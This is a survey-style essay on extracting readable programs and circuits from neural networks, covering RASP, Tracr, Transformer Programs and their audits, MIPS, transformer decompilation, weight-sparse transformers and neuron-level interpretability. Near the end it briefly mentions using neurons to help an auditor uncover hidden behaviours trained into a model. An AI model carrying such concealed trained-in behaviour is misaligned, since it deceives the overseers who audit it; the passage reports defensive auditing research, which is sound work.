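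Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, built a small language called RASP from these steps. `select` compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. `aggregate` averages a value over the marked positions, so the two together do the work of an attention head. Element-wise operations, such as adding 1 to every number in a sequence, do the work of a feed-forward layer. The following program makes a histogram, which here means replacing each letter with the number of times it occurs:

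```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
```

For the word "hello", `select` marks both l's for each l, and only the letter itself for every other letter. `selector_width` counts the marks for each letter, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

Attention can only average values, so a transformer has to derive a count from an average. To count the l's in a word that has two, it puts a start marker in front of the word. For each l, the attention head gives equal weight to the marker and the two l's. The marker has the value 1 and the letters have the value 0, so the average is 1/3. A feed-forward layer then turns the average x into the count, 1/x - 1, which is 2.

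A RASP program also shows how many layers and heads a transformer needs for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes, and most of them got at least 99.5% of the tokens right. Reversing a sequence takes two layers, and with only one, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. Sorting should also take two, but a transformer with one layer did nearly as well. It had apparently learned to count how often each of the 100 possible tokens occurred and write them out in order, which is not how the RASP program sorts.

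*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler works out which values each variable can take, builds an attention head or a feed-forward layer for each operation, and arranges them in layers. Each variable gets its own section (an orthogonal subspace) of the list of numbers passed between layers. Anyone who knows which section holds which variable can watch the variables change as the network runs. Researchers can also test interpretability tools on such a network, because they already know the correct explanation of how it works.

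Further training may make the explanation wrong. Tracr's networks use much more space than they need, so Lindner and colleagues took one that sorts numbers and used gradient descent to compress its data into shorter vectors. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but it stored each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate slot for every possible position, so the compiler's labels no longer matched what the network stored.

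In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compiled a more general language into transformers. They could explain every connection because they had designed the network themselves.

### Training a network that converts to Python

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) set out to learn the program through training. They kept Tracr's separate sections, so every variable has a name and a fixed place. The network starts with two variables, the token and its position, and each attention head adds one more.

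A head learns which variables to read, selecting each with a row of weights that has a 1 for the chosen variable and a 0 for the others. It also learns a matching rule, a table that pairs each value of one variable with exactly one value of another. The head then copies a value from the nearest matching position, or from the start marker if none matches. Some heads instead add up values from all the matching positions, which lets the network count. A feed-forward layer reads two variables and looks up the result in a table.

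In the simplest test, the input alternated between letters and numbers and ended with a letter. The network had to output the number that followed the same letter earlier, so the answer for a1b2b2a is 1. The trained program has two attention heads. The first copies each token to the next position, so each number is stored with the letter before it. In the example, the second head uses the final a to find the number stored with an a, and copies that number. The program is easy to explain and made no mistakes on the test data.

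Training relaxes these choices with a method called Gumbel-softmax. Each option has a score. Training adds random noise to the scores, which gives weaker options an occasional chance, and converts them into weights that add up to 1:

`weight of option i = exp(noisy score i / T) / sum over all options j of exp(noisy score j / T)`

T is called the temperature. If two options have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.58 and 0.42 at a temperature of 3, so the network runs a blend of both. At a temperature of 1 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and at 0.01 the better option has nearly all the weight. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training. Software then kept only the highest-scoring option for each choice and printed the tables as if-statements.

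The final step is still numerical, carried out by a classifier that has a weight for every combination of a variable's value and a possible answer. For each answer, it adds up the weights that match the variables' current values, then picks the answer with the highest total. The weights are decimals stored in a separate file, so the if-statements show how the program computes its variables but not how much each one counts toward the answer.

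### Sorting by rules of thumb

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from the RASP paper, with sequences of at most 8 or 16 tokens. On five of them, the best program got more than 99% of the tokens right. On the double histogram task, which is to count, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does, the best program got 98.4%. The hardest task was frequency ranking, which is to list the different tokens from the most to the least common, with ties in order of first appearance. The best program got 75.7% on that task.

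Many of the programs don't look like anything a person would write. In RASP, four lines are enough to sort numbers without duplicates. They count how many numbers are smaller than each one and move it to that position. A learned sorting program with over 99% accuracy had about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights. This is the matching rule of one of its eight heads:

```
def predicate_0_0(position, token):
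    if position in {0}:
        return token == "3"
    if position in {1, 2}:
        return token == "1"
    if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}:
        return token == "4"
    if position in {7}:
        return token == "0"
```

At positions 1 and 2, the head looks for a 1 anywhere in the list, and finding one makes the classifier more likely to output a 1 at that position. At positions 3 to 6, it does the same with a 4. These are reasonable guesses about where a number will end up in a short list. The program's accuracy comes from adding up many such guesses, so a reader who understands this head completely still doesn't know how the program sorts.

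The design of the language is partly responsible. A matching rule pairs each value with only one other value. This makes the rule easy to read, but it also makes it hard to express "smaller than", which the four-line program depends on. Friedman and colleagues briefly tried rules that could match several values. Performance was similar, but the programs were harder to understand.

Transformer Programs are also hard to train. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and when the researchers doubled both the vocabulary and the maximum length from 8 to 16, the gap grew to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the search, since a perfect Transformer Program exists for many of these tasks. They wrote one for reversal with two heads. Trained from a random start, the model got only about 24% of the tokens right. When the researchers set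 the heads' choices and the feed-forward layer's inputs by hand and left the rest to training, accuracy reached 99.9% in two of three runs. When they also left the second head's matching rule to training, no run got above about 40%. Gradient descent probably gets stuck much as it did in TerpreT.

Making the model readable hurt performance much less on tasks with real text. In one task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, the Transformer Program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer of similar size and 66.2 for a method that gives every word its most common label. F1 combines how many of the marked names are correct with how many of the actual names the system found. On three of four text classification tasks, the program was within a point of the ordinary transformer. But a method that only counts words came within 1.2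 points of the program on the same three, so these tasks may not need much of what a transformer can do.

Parts of the program for names are readable. To tell places from organisations, one head copies a feature of the previous word, and the value `V03` makes a place more likely. The words with this value include "at" and "In", which often come before places, but also "Saturday" and "match". Nobody chose these groups, so a reader has to guess what `V03` means from a list of words, much as they have to guess what DreamCoder's unnamed functions do.

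After software removed unreachable branches and merged similar ones, the best program for each of the seven tasks had between 160 and 892 lines, down from as many as 9,975. A programmer can step through these programs with an ordinary Python debugger. Friedman and colleagues conceded that the programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive", and suggested reading the larger ones as collections of separate features rather than as single algorithms.

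### Correct tokens and correct answers

For *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), an audit published in October, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke trained 2,160 of these programs on nine tasks to find out how many were correct. The two additional tasks, adding one- or two-digit numbers with and without letters that mark each digit's place, came from *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues.

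The earlier results give accuracy per token, but one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. A program that gets each of seven positions right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole answer right only 48% of the time. The table shows the best program's accuracy on each task, in per cent.

| Task | Tokens right, Friedman and colleagues | Tokens right, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers right, Lee and colleagues |
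|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sorting | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversal | 99.8 | 99.96 | 99.8 |
| Balanced brackets, one kind | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| Balanced brackets, two kinds | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| Double histogram | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Frequency ranking | 75.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 |
| Addition with hints | – | 91.5 | 39.7 |
| Addition | – | 75.1 | 2.7 |

On the easier tasks, the token score is close to the percentage of answers that are entirely correct. For frequency ranking, the token score is 82.9%, but five answers in six are wrong. The token score for this task also gives credit for the unused positions at the end of each answer, which probably inflates it.

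The histogram and sorting programs answered every test question correctly but fail on other inputs of the same kind. To find such failures, Lee and colleagues used an existing tool that translates a program's rules, tables and classifier weights into logical conditions for Z3, the constraint solver from the TerpreT comparison. Here the program is fixed, and Z3 searches for an input for which the program gives a wrong answer. The researchers ran the Python program on each input Z3 found and accepted the input only if the answer was wrong. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the program is correct for all inputs of the length checked, provided the translation is accurate.

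Such proofs soon became impractical. For the double histogram, Z3 took about 100 minutes to check all inputs with six values, and it had not finished checking those with seven after eight hours. The researchers therefore ran the program on all 279,936 seven-value inputs. Any network can be tested this way, readable or not, so for tasks this small, checking is a weak reason to want source code. The code was more useful for finding out what had gone wrong.

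### Seven fours

The histogram program failed on a list of seven 4s. The correct answer is 7 at every position, but the program gave 6. The relevant part of its code is easy to follow:

```
elif q_token in {"4"}:
    return k_token == "4"
```

This rule marks every 4, and the next lines correctly add up the marks to get 7. But the classifier can choose only from answers that occurred in its training data, and no training example had needed a 7, so its labels run from 1 to 6. The first line of the weights file shows the cause, but someone who read only the counting code would find nothing wrong with it.

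There are 335,922 possible inputs with one to seven values and six different symbols. Only six have the answer 7, so a random test can easily miss them all. Lee and colleagues added training examples with large counts and retrained five models from different starting points. All five then answered every possible input correctly. But the missing label was only part of the problem. Another model with the original training had failed on 42 inputs, and in 36 of these the largest count was 6, a label it already had.

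The same remedy worked badly for sorting. One sorting program turned six 3s into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Adding more examples with repeated values fixed lists of six identical numbers, but the average number of failures rose from 11 to 48 out of 19,530 possible inputs. The researchers tried several other mixtures of examples, and after about 30 retraining runs they had a single model with no errors. A reader may find the cause of an error in the code and still be unable to fix it through training.

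### A program nobody has read as a whole

Frequency ranking was harder to explain. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the calculation for the second place. One head had correctly counted four 4s. Without this count, the classifier would have scored 3, the right answer, slightly above 4, at 15.894 to 15.797. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 but the score for 4 by only 1.445, so 4 won by 14.353 to 7.310.

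A new program, trained on more examples with ties, answered 4, 1, 1. It also counted the two 3s correctly, but the count again lowered the score of the right answer. The answer 1 scored highest at 13.771, just ahead of 4 at 13.766, while 3 scored only 9.036.

These explanations are precise, and anyone can check the sums. But they show only which number decided the answer for one input. They don't explain why a larger count of 3s should make the answer 3 less likely. The same count also feeds into later steps of the program. The two programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, and each has 96 heads and lookup layers. Lee and colleagues wrote that they had not recovered the full ranking algorithm of either.

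Length is one difficulty, and another is that a correct program in this language may be no easier to read. A matching rule can test whether two values are equal but cannot directly test whether one position comes before another, which is needed to break ties. Lee and colleagues hand-wrote a correct ranking program with only two layers, but it relies on a lookup table whose size grows roughly as N^V, where N is the input length and V is the number of distinct symbols. For eight positions and six symbols, the table has on the order of 260,000 entries. Lee and colleagues do not rule out a shorter solution.

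Their handwritten addition program is more like the method people learn at school. It works out whether each column produces a carry, passes one on or stops it, and needs n + 2 layers for numbers with n digits. After the researchers changed the training data and enlarged the model, the best learned program got 76.3% of the sums right. One of its mistakes was 19 + 22 = 31, the answer one gets by forgetting the carry.

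### What discretisation costs

One addition model lost most of its accuracy in discretisation. Partway through training, when it could still blend several options, it got 90.5% of the sums right, but the Python program extracted from it at that point got 14.2%. Programmatic policies trained with π-PRL had lost performance in the same way.

Lowering the temperature gradually should prevent this by giving the rest of the network time to adjust. It helped, but the same model had still dropped to 56.1% by the end of training. On the double histogram task, five models each peaked above 99.8% accuracy. By the end, one still had a perfect score, and the others had fallen to 96.9%, 92.1%, 77.3% and 32.0%. The Python program matches the network only after discretisation, so a high score from earlier in training may not apply to the final program.

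### Formulas instead of tables

Ordinary transformers are harder to convert, although Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) found that conversion often works for those that can handle longer inputs than they were trained on. In *Weights to Code*, published in January 2026, Zhang, Bi and colleagues changed the design instead. Each variable in their Discrete Transformer is a single number that can take any value. Attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and tiny networks, usually with two inputs each, do all other calculations before the final weighted sum.

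The temperature falls during training, as in Transformer Programs, until every choice of input is definite. The tiny networks are still networks after training, so software searches for a formula that reproduces each one's outputs, a method called symbolic regression. The software also tests whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula.

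One task was to output 1 if exactly one of the last two inputs is 1. The extracted program comes down to this, where V0 is the current input and V1 and V2 are both copies of the previous one:

```
V3 = (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) * 3.57 - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

With the inputs 1 and 1, the program gives about -0.01, and with 1 and 0 it gives about 1. Both are right after rounding, but few readers would recognise the rule from the program. Algebra software simplifies it to `x + p - 2*x*p`, where x is the current input and p the previous one. Readers can check this formula in their heads for all four possible pairs of inputs.

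The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were always right on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, solved 21, but it can't handle continuous quantities such as the height of a falling object, whereas the Discrete Transformer found accurate formulas for them. The Discrete Transformer's accuracy was only 2% on a task about motion in a magnetic field and 67% on one about division by three. The tasks suited the method, since Zhang and colleagues left out rules that a fixed formula can't express, such as recognising palindromes.

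These shorter formulas only approximate the discretised network, which Friedman and colleagues' Python reproduces exactly. The software also ignores heads that fit neither of its two patterns, though Zhang and colleagues report that these heads made no difference on their tasks. They also expect some calculations that draw on many positions to need more layers as the input gets longer.

The designers also have some control over which program comes out. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally used arithmetic, adding the difference between them to the earlier one if the later one was larger. When the researchers removed the tiny networks, it learned a head that simply copies the larger number. In a task about a spring, it normally learned this rule for the position y, given a series of inputs x:

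`y(t) = y(t-1) - y(t-2) + x(t)`

After they hid the two most recent positions, it found another:

`y(t) = -y(t-3) + x(t) + x(t-1)`

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so both describe the same motion. But the first is easier to recognise as describing a spring, because it contains the change in position from one step to the next.

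## Programs and circuits recovered from trained networks

Transformer Programs convert to Python because their designers restricted them from the start. Most networks have no such restrictions, so people who want to read one can either translate it into a program or study its neurons and connections. Translation has so far worked only for small networks trained on a single task. Researchers have read parts of much larger networks, including language models, but they usually cannot explain how the parts together produce an answer.

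### A recurrent network turned into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, the method that Zhang and colleagues later compared with their Discrete Transformer. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one element at a time and update a hidden state, a short list of numbers, at every step:

`new state = f(old state, input)`

`output = g(new state)`

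Here f and g are small ordinary networks. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that gets every test answer right. The size alone can be informative. For the task of returning the element from k steps earlier, the smallest network it found had k + 1 numbers in its hidden state, enough to store the current element and the k before it.

Next, the software collects the hidden states that occur while the network runs. When the inputs are bits or whole numbers, these states often form a limited number of tight clusters. The network is then a finite state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a table of which state follows which. For adding two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four clusters, which can stand for the four combinations of two bits. The software can't tell which cluster means which combination, so it tries all 24 assignments and keeps the one that gives the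 shortest program. This is the result in simplified form, with clearer names in place of the software's single letters:

```
carry = 0
for each pair of digits x and y:
    output x ^ y ^ carry
    carry = 1 if x + y + carry > 1, else 0
```

The variables x and y are the next digits of the two numbers. The sign `^` gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The line for the next carry gives 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1. The software recovered this rule from a network that was never given a rule for carrying. Michaud and colleagues then used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof applies to the network only while its hidden states stay in the four clusters.

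Whole numbers need a different decoding step. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the software can rewrite the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and increased by 0.2. When the hidden state contains several numbers, the software looks for a grid in the same way. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables.

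A program can correctly reproduce what a network does and still be very hard to read. One network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. The first program extracted from it had starting values of 198, -11, -3, 483 and 0, and lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. The network had stored the five numbers in scrambled combinations, which works just as well as storing them separately. When MIPS unscrambled the hidden state before writing the code, the new program gave the same answers, but it passed each number from one variable to the next and ended with `y = a+b+c+d+e`.

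MIPS found fully correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, found them for 30. Both solved 19 of the tasks, while MIPS alone solved 13 and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo was given short example lists and three attempts, while each of MIPS's networks trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. Michaud and colleagues had also left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly. They claimed only that MIPS could find programs without having learned from human code, not that it was better at programming. Language models have improved greatly since then, so GPT-4 Turbo's score is now mainly of historical interest.

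The software failed to find the formula for subtracting one absolute value from another because it needed an exact fit and a few entries in the extracted table were wrong. A person could have seen the formula anyway. On tasks about which number occurs most often, the network used quantities that varied continuously, so there was no finite state machine to extract.

### An exact translation for transformers

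Transformers need a different approach because they don't keep one small state that they update step by step. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate trained transformers into D-RASP, a variant of RASP. The transformers are built like the language model GPT-2 but are much smaller, and each was trained by standard methods on one task. The `select` operation, which marks pairs of positions in RASP, gives each pair a score in D-RASP. `aggregate` then takes an average in which higher scores count for more, as in a real attention head.

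The main obstacle is that a transformer stores all its information about a position in one list of numbers, and the individual numbers seldom mean anything. But the list starts as the sum of two parts, one for the token and one for its position, and the D-RASP program keeps these in separate variables. `token` has a slot for each possible symbol, and `pos` has a slot for each possible position. When an attention head moves information, the program creates new variables for what came from the token and what came from the position.

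The weights then become tables that a person can look things up in. For the part of a head that compares symbols with symbols, the table is

`table = E^T * Q^T * K * E`

where E turns a symbol into the model's internal numbers, and Q and K are the head's weights for the position that receives information and the position that supplies it. (The raised T means that a matrix is flipped along its diagonal.) With an alphabet of 26 letters, the table has 26 rows and 26 columns, whether the internal lists have 16 numbers or 256. An entry might show how strongly a position with an "a" attends to one with a "b".

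Keeping everything separate makes the program long. In a transformer with four heads in each layer, each variable can stay as it is or pass through one of the four heads, and each of the five results can then go through the feed-forward layer or skip it. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with every layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. In the fourth layer, each head has to compare all 2,000 variables with one another, which takes 4 million lines per head. The full program has 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 with four.

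The translation also depends on an assumption about layer normalisation, which rescales the list of numbers at several points in the network. It subtracts the average from each number and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of their spread. The list 1, 3, 5 becomes about -1.22, 0, 1.22, and so does 2, 6, 10, although its numbers are twice as spread out. Each result depends on every number in the list, so the program can't treat the variables separately. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a fixed constant. A constant of 0.61 gives the right result for the first list but turns the second into -2.44, 0, 2.44. The replacement is therefore safe only if the lists that occur in the network all have about the same spread. If the replacement changes nothing, the program provably gives the same outputs as the transformer on every input within the model's maximum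 length.

### From 16 million lines to three

Nobody could read 16 million lines, so the next step is causal pruning. The software attaches a gate to each part of the program and trains the gates to remove as many parts as possible without changing the answers much. It replaces each removed part with a constant. It works in stages, starting with whole groups of lines, so that it never has to write out the full program. It also adjusts the constants for layer normalisation during the same training.

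The software then tries to replace the remaining tables with simple ready-made operations called primitives. The primitive `k == q` selects positions with the same value, and `k == q-1` selects the position just before. Another primitive keeps only the largest entry of a list. When no primitive fits, the software simplifies the table as far as it can, ideally to a few whole numbers, and a person has to interpret what is left.

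The program succeeds if it gives the same answer as the transformer on at least 90% of random test inputs. An input counts only if the two agree at every position where the model must produce an output. This is stricter than scoring each token separately, which made some Transformer Programs look much better than they were. Still, a successful program may disagree with the network on up to one input in ten, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the threshold by common sense. Random tests can also miss rare errors, such as the one a Transformer Program made on a list of seven fours.

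The shortest result came from transformers trained to find the most frequent character in a string. In words, the program does this:

```
shares = average of the characters in the string
scores = shares
answer = probabilities based on the scores
```

In "banana", the a has a share of 1/2, the n 1/3 and the b 1/6. The program uses these shares directly as scores, so the a gets the highest probability. A reader can understand this in a minute and see why the length of the string makes no difference. The 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program both shrank to three lines that do the same thing. Almost all of the longer program was routes through the network that had little effect on its answers.

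### Which transformers had short programs

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to about 50 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They expected to find short programs only in models that handled the longer inputs well, because earlier theoretical work had linked this ability to short RASP programs. Some tasks were algorithms such as sorting and copying. The others used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, and the model had to list the symbols that could come next.

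| | Coped with longer inputs | Successfully decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The pattern is clear for the algorithmic tasks, but it is partly due to how the programs were tested. A program had to match the model on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including the long ones that the weaker models got wrong, and wrong answers seldom follow a short rule. When the researchers required a match only at the training lengths, they could decompile some of the weaker models. The rest may use a complicated mixture of rules of thumb, as many Transformer Programs do.

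Decompilation failed for five formal languages even though the models could handle longer inputs. Those models may not contain a short program, or the method may have missed it. For brackets nested to a limited depth, decompilation worked with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not with 3, where the replacement for layer normalisation failed. The failure at depth 3 looks more like a limit of the method, since it would be odd if only that model had no short program.

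Several of the recovered programs are ones a programmer might hope to find. To copy a string with no repeated symbols, the transformer uses the same two steps as the simplest Transformer Program, even though its design did not force it to be readable. It first stores each symbol together with the one before it. Then, to continue after "c" when copying "fcha", it looks for the symbol stored with a preceding "c" and outputs "h". Researchers call this mechanism an induction head and had already found it in language models.

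The sorting program is also easier to explain than the roughly 300 lines that Friedman and colleagues extracted. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the model writes the sorted list one number at a time. An attention head gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the one just written. After 9, it gives more weight to 10 than to 15, and the next step keeps only the number with the most weight. After 15, no larger number remains, so the weight is spread thinly and the model stops. No primitive fitted either step, so a person had to work this out from pictures of the tables. The task was also easier than Friedman and colleagues' task, since a model that writes one number at a time can use the last number it wrote.

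One task can lead to more than one program. To copy strings in which each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs only once, one program used a variable with a slot for every possible sequence of three symbols, which would be 17,576 slots for 26 letters. Another used only `select` and `aggregate`. Models trained from different random starts can also yield different programs, although Huang and colleagues found that these were often similar.

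They doubt that the method could turn a whole language model into a simple program, because such a model learns from extremely varied text and has to store grammar and facts about the world as well as algorithms. They think it more plausible that a language model contains short programs for particular jobs, and the induction heads are some evidence for this. Nobody has yet used their method to look for other such programs. They designed it for GPT-2's way of representing positions, which most current language models don't use.

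### Transformers with most of their weights at zero

People who study a network's own parts look for circuits, which are hard to find in an ordinary transformer because nearly every neuron is connected to everything else. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI avoided this by forcing most weights to zero while training models to predict the next token in Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights. They gradually reduced the number kept, from all the weights at the start to only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

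They then tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used software to search for the smallest circuit that could reach an average loss of 0.15 with the rest of the network frozen at its average values. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

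The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is either a neuron or one of the channels that carry numbers between layers. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model then outputs the matching mark. This explanation is easy to follow, and the diagram behind it is complete.

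Another circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, since `.add` should follow a set and `+=` a string. One attention head copies the name `current` to the place where the program assigns the variable its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. This circuit has seven channels in its attention heads, and Gao and colleagues describe it as only partly interpretable.

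The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day each. Parts of even these circuits can serve other functions. The four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. Some nodes, but not all, had the same meaning throughout the training data.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually. The tests covered one of the OpenAI coding models and a model trained on simple stories. Ordinary models, including the 70-million-parameter language model Pythia-70m, did far worse.

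A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same capability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect weight-sparse models to ever match the most capable models.

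They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate the internal numbers of one into those of the other. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked examples in a model with four layers, so it is too early to say whether bridges can explain large models.

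### Neurons with one main job

Ordinary networks may not need such drastic changes. For several years, most researchers thought that single neurons were a bad place to look for meaning. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish that view but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was mostly wrong.

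Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in network design, using the same data and about the same number of weights, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions stood for broader concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a single neuron might cover all cars, where a larger network had one for each of several kinds.

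Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counted these two directions, called poles, separately. About 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

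The 90% is a preliminary estimate, and it depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata considers this natural growth from one idea to a related one, but someone stricter could count two jobs. The estimate also depends on how many weak responses one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score.

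In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic follow-up tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of responses in the groups each token used raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the few occasions when it responds strongly.

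They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, much as GPT-3.5 named LILO's functions, but they tested the descriptions more thoroughly. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage had activated the neuron or was random text. This is fairly easy, because random text is usually about something else. Predicting how strongly the neuron responded at every token was harder. When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted the predicted strong responses, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

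Even if every neuron had a good description, a large model can use too many neurons in one prediction for anyone to read all their descriptions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a short pseudonymous forum post, repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. A single behaviour may need far fewer, and the post credits the research group Transluce with showing that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful.

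In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, related work published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to a model's output instead of what makes it respond. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" when the text is about either a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate the neuron have this output in common, but a list of them would look like an arbitrary mixture. "John" didn't appear in an automatic description of when the neuron responds.

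In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. The 1% figure measures something different from the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B. It counts only unrelated concepts added at the same time, so it would miss a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

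Some of this work is already useful, even without a complete account of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking a complete account, as Lindsey (2026) explained in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. For a long time the team mainly wanted to break networks down into understandable components, but it now gives more attention to safety problems it can help with within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

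### The same job as a circuit and as a program

A circuit is usually specific to one template of input. When a transformer copies a string of ten different symbols, for example, the symbol it needs might be in any of the ten positions, so the circuit has to include a connection from each position to the answer. A string of 20 symbols would need another circuit with more connections. The program replaces all of these connections with one `aggregate` operation, which works for any length. Huang and colleagues add that most circuits only show which components matter, while a program also has to specify what each component does.

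The circuits in weight-sparse transformers are better than most in this respect. Gao and colleagues keep or remove each node at all positions together, so the same circuit can run on strings of different lengths. They also describe what the nodes do, but people wrote those descriptions, and software selected the nodes for one narrow task.

Both methods found a network that counts brackets by averaging. In one of OpenAI's coding models, a circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give only 0.04. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the full model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and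 it did. An extra opening bracket in a comment before the list made it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so the weakness revealed by the circuit wasn't peculiar to sparse models.

The decompiled program for brackets nested up to four deep also uses averages, but it avoids the problem. Each string begins with a start marker, and the program allows another opening bracket only if

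`share of opening brackets - share of closing brackets < 4 * share of start markers`

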